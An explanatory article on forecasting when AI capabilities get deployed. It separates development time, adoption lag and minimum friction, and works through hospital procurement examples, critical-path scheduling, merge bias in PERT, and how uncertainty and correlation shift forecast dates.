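# How to model the time before an AI capability is deployed: development time, adoption lag and minimum friction

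## What has to happen between a working AI capability and its use?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give a date by which some AI system will be able to do a task, such as reading a chest X-ray or writing a working program. People usually start using AI for that task later, because somebody first has to buy the system, check it, fit it into the existing work and learn to use it. These steps can take anywhere from an afternoon to decades.

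Some forecasters deliberately separate feasibility from adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and instructed respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The combined forecast from 1,714 responses gave a 50% chance by 2047. Because this forecast leaves out adoption, an employer can't treat it as an estimate of when competitors will replace their staff.

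*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, divides the path from a working capability to its use into three stages. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the stages also apply to narrower capabilities.

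- Capability existence: an AI system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment: the capability is part of widely used products or ways of working, but broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
- Onset of societal transformation: the capability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

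Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. They also show how much the gaps between stages vary. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither case is much of a guide to how long a hospital would take to adopt AI, since opening an account on a free website is about as easy as adoption gets and rebuilding a factory around electric motors is near the other extreme.

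RAND's second stage concerns wide use, but many practical questions concern a single user. Two narrower dates are more convenient for those questions. The capability date is the day an AI system first performs a given task well enough for a given use. The deployment date is the day a given user starts using that capability outside a trial.

Whether a capability works "at the level a given use needs" depends partly on its running cost. Second Thoughts' *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, a 2023 blog post, gives the example of a human-level system that would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour but would transform the economy at $1 an hour. If running costs fall tenfold every two years, which was the post's rough estimate, the lower price arrives six years after the higher one. That estimate is old and may be well off, but at any plausible rate, what looks like the same capability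 has a different capability date for a rich laboratory than for an ordinary employer.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

Hospitals are a good running example because researchers have studied in some detail how they buy AI. In 2023 NHS England, the body that leads England's public health service, put £21 million into AI tools that examine chest X-rays and CT scans, for use in 66 hospital trusts, which are organisations that each run one or more hospitals. Two studies evaluated the programme: *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) and *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The tools only assist a human, who reads the scan first and then looks at the AI's output.

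First, the supplier develops the system to a standard set by the hospital. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives an example in which a hospital asks for an AUC of at least 0.85. AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen diseased scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect system would score 1. The hospital also asks for a further test on 500 of its own CT scans, even if the system has performed well on other hospitals' patients.

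Then the hospital has to buy the system. In the English programme, regional groups of trusts called imaging networks did the buying. Each network assembled a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others, wrote a specification, received four to nine bids, scored them and moved to contracts. Suppliers could bid only if they had passed a national check on medical-device rules, data protection and cybersecurity. Ramsay and colleagues found that complaints from losing suppliers, including legal challenges, slowed contracting.

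Security and legal review involves many people. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital that installed a language model on its own infrastructure. Approval required a coordinated review by the board of directors, data protection, information security, compliance and the works council (the employees' representatives). The information security officer also required a live audit. In England, each trust had its own forms and committees, some of which met infrequently, so a network could not file one application for all its members.

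A pilot is a limited trial that an organisation runs before committing to full use. Some English trusts began in "shadow mode", in which the AI processed real scans but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients. This exposed faults in the flow of data between the AI and the hospital's image archive. Some services then let a few trained clinicians use the tool before everyone else.

Staff training happens more during the pilot than after it. Eight of the ten networks in the 2025 evaluation chose "super users", clinicians who would learn the tool and then teach their colleagues. In the sessions the researchers observed, the supplier's staff demonstrated the tool on the local diagnostic system and stressed that readers must finish their own assessment before opening the AI's.

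A hospital's deployment date is when staff begin to rely on the tool in ordinary care. NHS England had hoped that trusts would reach this point from December 2023; by November 2024, 24 of the 66 had. Even then, the tool may not bring the intended benefit. *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, from the biomedical research centre at University College London Hospitals, reports a randomised trial across five NHS trusts. AI flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could review them sooner, but the researchers found no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis. This may be partly because the rest of the care pathway stayed the same.

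The two NHS evaluations describe the work in enough detail to show roughly which steps a hospital could do before the system exists, though neither evaluation sorts the steps that way.

| Step | Could start before the system exists | Needs the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Setting the accuracy the hospital will require | Testing on the hospital's own scans |
| Procurement | Budget, panel, draft specification, general vetting of suppliers | Demonstrations, scoring of bids on performance, final contract |
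| Security and legal review | Common forms, rules on data and responsibility | Software audit, list of hazards, final approval |
| Pilot | Figures on current performance, a common IT platform | Connection to local systems, shadow mode |
| Staff training | General course on AI, choice of super users | Practice with the tool's own display |
| Full use | Nothing | Everything |

Doing the work in the left-hand column early can save considerable time. One English network had already standardised its IT across trusts, so it could do integration work once that other networks repeated for each trust. Another network tried to standardise during the programme, which delayed its AI tools. Early work is risky, however, because a specification written before anyone has seen the system may include the wrong requirements.

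Some checks that come before procurement may still have to wait until the system exists. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study of medical AI conducted with lawyers, assigns legal and privacy checks to four periods: before procurement, during procurement, during trialing, and deployment with monitoring. One check in the earliest period is whether the hospital's security risk assessment covers the outside companies involved and the data risks of the language model, which is hard to complete before there is a model to assess.

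A hospital can remove some of the delay in the right-hand column. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a long project meeting to go through the hazard documents on the spot, which sped up approval. Waiting for a committee is late work that can be reduced, but it is much harder to shorten the time a new tool must run in shadow mode to show how it fails.

### The durations on one timeline

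Suppose now that the hospital is waiting for a better system that nobody has built yet. Five durations describe its position.

- Development time (D) is the time from today to the capability date.
- The starting point (s) is the time from today until the adopter, here the hospital, begins to prepare.
- Adoption lag (A) is the time the adopter needs for preparation that could in principle start before the capability exists. This is the left-hand column of the table.
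- Minimum friction (m) is the time taken by steps that can start only once the capability exists and that nobody can shorten below some floor.
- The observed gap (L) is the deployment date minus the capability date.

With made-up numbers, in months from today:

```
month  0           6                   16              24        29
       |-----------|-------------------|---------------|---------|
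D      |===============================================|
s      |===========|
A                  |===================|
m                                                      |=========|
L                                                      |=========|
```

The hospital starts preparing at month 6, finishes at month 16, and waits eight months for the system, which appears at month 24. Connecting it and running it in shadow mode take five more months, so the hospital goes live at month 29. Someone who compares only the capability and deployment dates sees a five-month gap and misses the ten months of preparation.

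If the same hospital instead does nothing until the system appears, then prepares, and then runs the pilot, it goes live at month 39 and the outsider records a gap of 15 months. The amount of work is the same, so L depends on when the adopter started as well as on how hard adoption is.

Economists generally use "adoption lag" for what is called the observed gap L here. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, use the term for the time between the invention of a production method and its adoption, and estimate an average of 47 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo use it the same way in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization. Both papers also write the lag as D, which stands for development time here.

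Estimates for medical AI are often values of L too, because they count from when the capability exists. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that diagnostic systems often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training after they match humans in research settings. Using such a figure as A and then adding m counts the late steps twice. If the adopters in the sample prepared early, the figure may instead be too small for A, just as the five months in the timeline are fewer than the hospital's true A of ten.

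All of these durations are uncertain, so forecasters describe each with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value or range of values. The median is the value with equal probability on either side. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. If a system is equally likely to arrive in one, two or nine years, the median is two years and the mean is four.

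### When the capability is dangerous

The hospital wants its system and loses something by waiting, but for some capabilities delay is welcome. Capability-driven risk is harm that becomes possible once someone can use a capability, so it matters who that someone is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts an impressive skill as dangerous only when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. The test is how much closer the skill brings a particular actor to a particular outcome.

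Such harm can occur before a capability is widely used. Second Thoughts argues that a few expert-level systems in a single laboratory might be enough to help design a biological weapon, provided they also understood production and distribution, whereas economy-wide upheaval would take many millions of them. Bengio and colleagues classify harms that result from widespread deployment separately, as systemic risks. For capability-driven risk, the relevant deployment date is often the date when the first adopter starts using the capability. A hospital's delays are poor evidence of how long that adopter will take, because it may have no procurement panel or safety committee.

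Whoever the adopter is, a forecaster with estimates of D and A has to decide whether to add them, take the longer, or use something in between. The sum rule adds them, on the grounds that adoption starts only after development ends. The maximum rule takes the longer, on the grounds that the two happen at the same time. The hospital that prepared early fits neither rule exactly, because its early preparation overlapped with development but its last five months of work could not.

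## Should development time and adoption lag be added, or should the longer be taken?

Suppose a hospital wants a system that is 24 months away, its own preparation takes 18 months, and connecting and testing the finished system takes another six. Two forecasters who agree on these numbers can still put the deployment date 18 months apart, because one uses the sum rule and gets 48 months, while the other uses the maximum rule and gets 30. Real durations are uncertain, but fixed numbers make the disagreement easier to see.

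### Why a buyer might have to wait

Development time and adoption lag should be added if a buyer can do nothing useful towards adopting a product before it exists. Testing and the final contract have to wait for the product, and an early specification may turn out to be wrong. A finance director may also refuse to set money aside for something that could arrive late or never.

The English chest-imaging programme gives this view some support, because buyers there struggled to assess even finished products. Ramsay and colleagues report that some members of the buying panels were not confident they could tell the bids apart. Suppliers' diagrams of how their tools would connect did not always match the local IT systems that hospitals had described. The networks in the study received bids from sixteen suppliers and chose only two. A hospital that had spent the previous year fitting its systems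 to one supplier's tool would have run a serious risk of choosing the wrong supplier.

Early work may also have to be redone. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a factory that makes a mould to specification, then has to alter or remake it because the designers have changed the product. Such rework reduces the time saved by starting early. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, a 1997 paper by Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, warns that overlapping can also raise costs and lower quality if managed carelessly. Its examples are pagers and car doors. A firm designing a car door knows fairly well what the final product will be, usually better than a hospital preparing for an AI system that nobody has built.

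### What a buyer can do early

The best argument for taking the longer of the two times is that a lot of preparation, such as a common IT platform, is useful whichever supplier wins the contract. A hospital can also describe its problem before anyone has solved it. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* reports suggestions from a workshop on how the NHS buys AI. One was to organise procurement frameworks, the standing arrangements through which public bodies buy, around clinical problems instead of types of technology. Another was to keep suppliers' compliance documents in the framework, where every buyer could use them.

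A buyer with enough money can go further and pay for preparation that may turn out to be useless. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the US government did this with Covid-19 vaccines. In some cases the government took on the financial risk so that companies could begin large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still running. It also backed candidates that worked in different ways, so the programme didn't depend on any one succeeding. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, and the first Americans received their shots on 14 December.

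Overlapping the trials with manufacturing helped less with producing the full quantity. The programme's goal was 300 million doses, and companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. The trials took longer than manufacturing the first dose but less time than manufacturing all 300 million. So even for a single product, which duration is longer can depend on how much deployment the forecaster means.

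The approval of medicines in England is a cheaper example. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses a new medicine, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether it is worth its cost to the health service. According to NICE's *Same time decisions on licensing and value*, NICE's guidance used to come out 90 days after the licence. Under a new pathway that opened in April 2026, NICE schedules its work earlier so that both decisions arrive together. MHRA's *Patients to get new medicines up to six months sooner* puts the expected gain at three to six months. Guidance from the MHRA (2026) adds that the pathway is optional and that each body keeps its own standards. The agencies therefore expect to save time mainly by starting some of the work sooner.

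### One formula for both rules

Let T be the time from today to the deployment date. The hospital finishes preparing s + A months from today, and the system exists D months from today. The final steps need both, so they start on whichever of those two dates is later, and they take m months. If max(x, y) means the larger of x and y, then

T = max(D, s + A) + m

A hospital that starts preparing today has s = 0, so T = max(D, A) + m, which is the maximum rule plus the final steps. A hospital that waits for the system has s = D. Its preparation ends at D + A, which can't be earlier than D, so T = D + A + m, the sum rule plus the same final steps. Starting dates in between give a T that is between these two values or equal to one of them.

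So if two forecasters agree about D, A and m but disagree about T, they must disagree about s. Neither rule holds in general, because the answer depends on when a particular adopter starts to prepare. A forecaster can often find that out by asking.

An adopter may also start after the capability date, since many organisations prefer to see how a new system works for others first. Then s is greater than D and T = s + A + m, which is later than the sum rule gives. The sum rule assumes that the adopter starts work on the day the system appears, so it is not the pessimistic case that people sometimes take it to be.

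Project planners have used the same arithmetic since the 1950s. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe a method that came out of work between the chemical company du Pont and the computer maker Remington Rand. A planner draws the project as a network, in which arrows stand for jobs and the points where arrows meet stand for events. The earliest time of each event then follows from the events before it:

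t_j = max(t_i + y_ij), taken over every job that leads into event j

Here t_i is the earliest time of event i, and y_ij is the duration of the job that runs from event i to event j. The planner adds the durations of jobs that follow one another and takes the latest finish wherever several paths meet.

The hospital's network has only four events. Call today event 0, the start of preparation event 1, the moment when both the preparation and the system are ready event 2, and deployment event 3. The method gives:

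- t_0 = 0
- t_1 = s
- t_2 = max(D, s + A)
- t_3 = max(D, s + A) + m

The last line is T. The wait before preparation is drawn as a job, even though nobody is working. Kelley and Walker do the same with waits for materials, plans or the authorisation of funds, because a wait delays a project just as work does.

The method also works when preparation has several parts. Suppose the hospital will have its budget by month 6 and its new IT platform by month 18, but its data-protection committee won't finish until month 26. If the system appears at month 24, the final steps start at month 26. Only the last part to finish matters, so the single figure for s + A is that part's finish date, not an average.

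### Dependencies between the steps

Whether two jobs can overlap depends on the kind of link between them. GAO, in its guide to assessing schedules, illustrates the main kinds with the building of a house:

- Finish-to-start: builders can't install the roof decking until they have finished installing the trusses.
- Start-to-start: painters can't start on the walls until somebody has started applying the drywall texture.
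- Finish-to-finish: landscapers can't finish grading the ground until the driveway is finished, though they may begin before then.

The sum rule applies when preparation can start only after development finishes (a finish-to-start link), whereas the maximum rule has no such link. If a hospital starts preparing only once it hears that a company has begun building the system, a start-to-start link fits, and the two jobs overlap for part of the time.

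Adoption as a whole has a finish-to-finish link to development, since the hospital can begin adoption work before the system exists but can't go live without it. This link is hard to use in calculations because it doesn't specify how much adoption work remains on the capability date. Splitting adoption into A and m solves this problem, because development then has an ordinary finish-to-start link to the final steps, while preparation can overlap with development. GAO recommends finish-to-start links for most of a detailed schedule and notes that they are easiest to use when planners break the work into small pieces.

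GAO also warns that a detailed schedule with too many overlapping links may be unrealistically optimistic. It is reasonable to suspect the same of a forecast that uses the maximum rule. Anyone who claims that adopters are preparing during development should be able to say what the preparation is and who is doing it.

### The hospital's 24 months

The results below use D = 24, A = 18 and m = 6. They are in months from today, except L, which is counted from the capability date.

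| Preparation starts (s) | Preparation ends (s + A) | System exists (D) | Hospital goes live (T) | Observed gap (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 12 | 30 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| 24 | 42 | 24 | 48 | 24 |

The hospital can wait until month 6 to start preparing without delaying deployment. Schedulers call this spare time float. After month 6, every month of waiting delays deployment by a month. Preparation is then critical, which is Kelley and Walker's term for a job whose delay causes an equal delay in the whole project. The critical path is an unbroken chain of critical jobs from the start of the project to its end.

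Suppose the developers are much faster than expected and D falls from 24 months to 6. The hospital that starts preparing today isn't ready until month 18, so it goes live only 6 months sooner, at month 24 instead of month 30. The hospital that waits for the system starts preparing at month 6 and finishes at month 24, so it goes live 18 months sooner, at month 30 instead of month 48.

The early starter still goes live first, but it gains less from the faster development. Once D drops below 18, its preparation determines when it goes live, and a system finished even earlier would sit unused. A hospital whose budget rules prevent it from starting before month 12 gains nothing, since it goes live at month 36 either way.

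If a forecaster brings a capability date forward by 18 months, then with these numbers the deployment date should move forward by the full 18 months only for adopters who were going to wait for the system.

By contrast, suppose the hospital cuts its preparation time, A, from 18 months to 12 while the system is still 24 months away. This saves six months if the hospital waits for the system before preparing, but nothing if it starts early, because it would have been ready before the system anyway.

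Suppose the hospital in the same example starts today and finishes preparing at month 18, but finds at month 24 that the new system makes a third of that preparation useless. Redoing it takes six months, so the final steps begin at month 30 and the hospital goes live at month 36. It would have gone live on the same date if it had waited a year to start and had no preparation to redo. If it has to redo all 18 months, it goes live at month 48, the date the sum rule gives, even though it started today.

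The formula can handle this if s means the start of preparation that will still be useful when the system arrives. But a forecaster then needs to know more than the date the hospital set up its committee. It may also be that hardly any adoption work can start early. Then A is close to zero, nearly all of the 24 months of adoption work belongs in m, and the hospital goes live at about month 48 whenever it starts. This seems like the most serious reason to add the durations, and a forecaster can settle it by checking which of the adopter's steps need the finished system.

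### How far apart the rules can be

Leave out m for a moment. The sum rule gives D + A and the maximum rule gives max(D, A). Adding two numbers is the same as adding the smaller to the larger, so

D + A = max(D, A) + min(D, A)

where min means the smaller of the two. The rules therefore differ by exactly the shorter duration. For D = 24 and A = 18 they give 42 and 24 months, which are 18 months apart.

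The shorter duration can't exceed the longer one, so the sum is at most twice the maximum, and it reaches that limit only when D and A are equal. Adding m back to both results brings their ratio closer to 1. For the hospital, the ratio falls from 1.75 (42 against 24) to 1.6 (48 against 30).

Adding the two times often gives nearly the same answer as taking the longer. If a capability is 20 years away and preparation takes 18 months, adding gives 21.5 years and taking the longer gives 20. The error in the 20-year estimate is likely to be much bigger than that difference. If the system goes on sale next month and preparation still takes 18 months, the results are 19 and 18 months. The choice matters most when development and preparation take about equally long. If a capability is ten years away and an industry needs ten years to reorganise, adding gives 20 years and taking the longer gives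 10.

The factor of two holds only for adopters who start by the capability date, because there is no limit to how late others can start.

### A test using warning time

Past cases can show which rule adopters have followed. Subtracting D from T gives a formula for the observed gap:

L = max(0, s + A − D) + m

Call D − s the warning time, meaning how long before the capability date the adopter started to prepare, and write it as w. Then, for any adopter who starts by the capability date,

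L = max(0, A − w) + m

With A = 18 and m = 6, an adopter with no warning has a gap of 24 months. Six months of warning reduces the gap to 18 months, twelve reduces it to 12, and eighteen reduces it to 6. More warning makes no difference, because preparation is complete and only the final steps remain.

Under the sum rule, w is always zero, so L = A + m, and the gap is 24 months whether the capability took one year to develop or ten. If adopters prepare in advance, the gap should be shorter for capabilities that people saw coming for longer, down to a minimum of m. A researcher could test this by collecting cases with different amounts of warning and checking whether the gap shrinks as warning increases.

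If every adopter in the sample had plenty of warning, L will be about m in every case and won't vary with D. The sum rule with a shorter adoption lag would produce the same pattern, so the sample needs some cases in which the capability came as a surprise. The researcher also has to date the start of actual preparation, such as the first budget or the first meeting of a buying panel, because a forecast that everyone read but nobody acted on gives no warning time in the sense used here.

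Capabilities that take longer to develop may also be harder to adopt. Adoption lag would then rise with development time, which could hide the effect of the extra warning. Comparing adopters of the same system that started preparing at different times avoids this problem, provided the early starters aren't just better run.

The American military illustrates the floor. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered its components to hand over catalogues of their data within 30 days and hiring plans within 60. It also told managers who buy AI to insist on modular interfaces, so that they can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. These preparations don't depend on any particular future model. The same memorandum set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, which amounts to an L of one month.

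Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, doubts in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the military's approval process can meet this target. Authorisation to run software on military networks, Courtney reports, routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. If that work can start only once a model is released, L cannot fall below about three months, however early the warning. The department has set up a board that can waive some requirements, but Courtney notes that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. A standing certification route, agreed before the next model appears, would move some of the work out of m and into A.

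### Durations that start on different days

Forecasters can easily make the mistake of adding a historical gap to a lag already counted from today. Suppose the hospital in the example has just started preparing and tells a forecaster that it will be ready in 18 months. The forecaster also finds that similar hospitals began using earlier systems 24 months after those systems appeared, and adds the two figures to get 42 months.

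The 18 months of preparation start today, while the 24-month historical gap starts when the capability exists. That gap already includes other hospitals' preparation, so the forecaster has counted preparation twice. The 42-month total also leaves out development time, so it would be the same even if the system were ten years away. The correct estimate for this hospital is 30 months.

The error is worse if the hospital instead estimates when it will be using the system. That estimate would be 30 months, which already includes the wait for the developers and the final steps. Adding the historical 24 months gives 54 months, six more than for a hospital that does nothing until the system appears.

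A forecaster should add a historical gap only to the development time, D. In this example, the total is 24 + 24 = 48 months, which is right for a hospital that waits, as the hospitals in the historical sample presumably did. That estimate is 18 months too long for the hospital that started preparing today, and a better one would use gaps from adopters that had a similar amount of warning. Forecasters can catch most of these mistakes by writing the starting date next to every duration before adding any of them.

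## What changes when the durations are uncertain?

When development time and adoption lag are uncertain, each rule combines two probability distributions instead of two numbers. Adding the two averages still gives the correct average for the sum rule, but taking the larger of the two can give too low an answer for the maximum rule. For example, if development takes exactly 2 years and preparation exactly 1.5, the maximum rule gives 2 years. If those figures are only averages, the average result can be 2.64 years.

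That figure is for a hospital where D averages 2 years, A averages 1.5 years, and there are no final steps (m = 0), with both durations following an exponential distribution. Under this distribution, the chance that a wait ends in the next week is the same however long it has already lasted. Real procurement doesn't work this way, since no hospital finishes preparing in the first week. But the distribution gives exact answers and has a long tail of late dates, as many real projects do.

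The chance that an exponential wait ends by time t is 1 − e^(−t/mean). The system therefore has a 63% chance of existing within two years, and the hospital has a 74% chance of finishing its preparation within two years of starting. We assume for now that the two durations are independent, meaning that knowing one would not help a forecaster predict the other.

### The chance of deployment by a given date

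A hospital that starts preparing today can deploy within two years only if both the system and the preparation are ready by then. In 100 possible futures, the system arrives in time in 63. The hospital is also ready in 74% of those 63, which leaves 47. So the chance is 47%, the product of the two separate chances. Rey-Bellet (2025), in *STAT 315*, a set of lecture slides, derives this product rule from the fact that the larger of two numbers is at most t exactly when both of them are. If F_D(t) is the chance that development is finished by time t, and F_A(t) the same for preparation, then

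P(max(D, A) ≤ t) = F_D(t) × F_A(t)

Under the sum rule, the hospital starts preparing only when the system arrives, so a slow development leaves less time for adoption. If the system arrives after six months, the hospital has 18 months left and a 63% chance of finishing within the two years. If it arrives after a year, the chance is 49%, and after 21 months it is only 15%. To get the overall chance, the forecaster goes through every possible arrival date, works out the chance that adoption fits into the time left, weights it by how likely that arrival date is, and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this a convolution:

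P(D + A ≤ t) = ∫ f_D(x) F_A(t − x) dx, for x from 0 to t

Here f_D(x) is the density of D, which measures how likely the system is to arrive around time x. For the hospital, the integral equals 1 − 4e^(−t/2) + 3e^(−2t/3), which is 32% at two years.

| Years from today | Chance of deployment, maximum rule | Chance of deployment, sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 2 | 47% | 32% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
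| 5 | 89% | 78% |

A forecaster who doesn't know whether the hospital will start today or wait can average the two columns. If both are equally likely, the chance of deployment within two years is about 39%.

### Means add, but medians do not

The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so the sum rule gives an average of 3.5 years. The average under the maximum rule is harder to calculate, but the University of Arizona's *Notes on Example 2.1* (2020) explains a method for exponentially distributed waits.

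The system arrives at a rate of 1/2 per year and the preparation finishes at a rate of 2/3 per year. The combined rate is 7/6 per year, so the first of them is ready after 6/7 of a year on average, or about 0.86 years. In 57% of futures the preparation finishes first, and the hospital waits another two years on average for the system, because the expected remaining time of an exponential wait doesn't depend on the time already spent. In the other 43% the system comes first, and the preparation takes another 1.5 years on average. The average time until both are ready is therefore 0.86 + 0.57 × 2 + 0.43 × 1.5, or about 2.64 years.

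When the durations are uncertain, the two rules differ by 0.86 years on average, compared with 1.5 years when the durations are fixed. The gap is still the shorter of the two durations, but either one may turn out to be shorter, so the average gap is less than the average of either duration. The choice between the rules therefore matters somewhat less here than it does with fixed durations.

Medians are easier to misuse, and many published forecasts are medians. The median of D is 1.39 years and the median of A is 1.04 years, which add up to 2.4 years, but the median of D + A is about 2.9 years. A forecaster who adds the medians gets a date by which the hospital has only a 41% chance of having deployed the system.

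Adding the median development time to the median adoption lag underestimates the median total when both distributions have a long right tail. A small chance of very late development or very slow adoption raises the mean of that duration but hardly affects its median. A long delay in either one is enough to make the total late, so the median of the total moves closer to its mean. If both distributions were symmetric and the durations independent, the two medians would add up to the median of the total.

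Adding pessimistic durations, by contrast, gives a total that is too long. A duration has a 90% chance of not exceeding its 90th percentile, which is 4.6 years for D and 3.5 years for A. These add up to about 8.1 years, but the 90th percentile of the total is only 6.8 years, because two independent durations are rarely both very long.

### Best guesses give a date that is too early

A forecaster who applies the maximum rule to the two mean durations gets 2 years, but the true mean time to deployment is 2.64 years. Applying the rule to the two medians gives 1.39 years, but the true median is 2.14, and the chance of deployment within 1.39 years is only 30%.

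This happens because early finishes don't fully offset delays. If the system arrives a year early, the hospital may still be preparing, and if the hospital is ready a year early, it may have no system to install. A delay in either can push back deployment, while an early finish helps only if the other isn't late.

Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, gives a short proof that holds for any distributions. In every possible future, the later of two finishing times is at least as late as either of them, so its average is at least as late as the later of their two averages. It equals that later average only if the same path is certain to be the longest.

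Project planners call the error merge bias, because it arises where parallel paths merge. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building project in which the plumbing test and the electrical test each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third such test it falls to 22%. In a hospital whose preparation has several parts, each manager can truthfully report that their own part will probably be on time, even though the whole will probably be late. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging tasks, and nobody had done a schedule risk analysis for it.

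The error dates back to PERT, a planning method that Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) described for the Polaris missile programme in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*. The planner estimates an average duration for each job, finds the path that is longest on those averages, and treats it as if it were the only path. According to Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, Malcolm and colleagues briefly admitted that the resulting estimates were "always too small".

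Charles Clark, one of PERT's inventors, soon published a way to calculate the correction. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, covers durations that follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, and allows them to be correlated. Write μ_D and μ_A for the two means, and a for the standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of the difference between the two durations. Let α = (μ_D − μ_A)/a, which is how far development's mean is ahead, counted in units of that spread. Then

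mean of max(D, A) = μ_D Φ(α) + μ_A Φ(−α) + a φ(α)

Φ(α) is the chance that development takes longer than preparation, and φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α. If the means are equal, the true answer is later than the best guess by about 0.4a. If one mean exceeds the other by 2a, the error is less than 0.01a and a forecaster can ignore it. With the hospital's means and standard deviations, the formula gives 2.77 years, close to the correct 2.64 even though exponential durations are far from normal.

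The size of the bias therefore depends on how close the two means are relative to the spread of the durations. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) simulated two parallel paths, each with a standard deviation of 1. One path had a mean of 10. The average finish time was 10.00 when the other path's mean was 5, 10.04 when it was 8, 10.35 when it was 9.5, and 10.56 when it was 10. With five paths, each with a mean of 10, the average was 11.24.

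MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined PERT's errors one by one. According to Ballesteros-Pérez's summary of their results, PERT underestimates the mean completion time unless one path is clearly the longest. It also overestimates the variance. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which the bias was so large that a manager would have thought the chance of finishing on time was very good when it was very poor.

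Fulkerson (1962), in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks*, proposed taking the average of the maximum, instead of the maximum of the averages, wherever paths merge. For the hospital, which has only one merge, this gives the full 2.64 years. In larger networks its date is still somewhat early, but never worse than PERT's. Ballesteros-Pérez combined several later corrections, including a version of Clark's formula, into a method that students can work by hand. Its average error in the mean was below 2% on the networks tested.

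Clark's formula is still used well outside project planning. A rover's wheel rests on the highest of several points whose heights are uncertain, so planning a route with only the average heights repeats the mistake of planning a project with average durations. In *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form*, Kučera and Zimmermann (2026) found that a method based on Clark's formula reduced the typical error in the average cost of a route from 2.3% to 0.19%.

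### Delays with a common cause

Independence is often a poor assumption. A funding crisis could slow both the company building the system and the hospital that wants to buy it. GAO gives the example of a new technology that turns out to be less mature than planners believed, which can lengthen design, fabrication and testing together. *Project Analytics* lists statistical independence among PERT's invalid assumptions.

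In the extreme case, the two durations are perfectly correlated. Whenever development takes twice its average time, adoption also takes twice its own average. Only the correlation has changed, and each duration has the same distribution as before.

Urgency may instead shorten adoption when a system arrives late. The hospital may be under more pressure to use the system, or its managers may have had time to agree that they want it. Suppose that whenever development takes more than two years, adoption takes half as long as it otherwise would. The table shows the effect of each assumption on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, in years from today.

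| | Sum rule: 10th / 50th / 90th | Maximum rule: 10th / 50th / 90th |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 / 2.9 / 6.8 | 0.7 / 2.1 / 5.3 |
| Perfectly together | 0.4 / 2.4 / 8.1 | 0.2 / 1.4 / 4.6 |
| Urgency after two years | 0.9 / 2.8 / 6.0 | 0.7 / 2.1 / 5.1 |

If a common cause makes development and adoption quick or slow together, the mean under the sum rule stays at 3.5 years, but the early dates get earlier and the late dates later. The percentiles do add up in this case, so a forecaster who adds medians or 90th percentiles is in effect assuming that the delays move together perfectly.

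Under the maximum rule, the same common cause makes all three dates earlier. Adoption always takes three quarters as long as development, so the hospital is always ready first and merge bias disappears. In less extreme cases the bias only shrinks. Van Slyke simulated two paths with an average length of 50 each. The average finish was 51.24 when the paths were separate, and between 50.80 and 51.09 when they shared some jobs.

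The formulas for the spread show why the two rules respond differently. If ρ is the correlation between D and A, and σ_D and σ_A are their standard deviations, then

variance of D + A = σ_D² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Dσ_A

variance of D − A = σ_D² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Dσ_A

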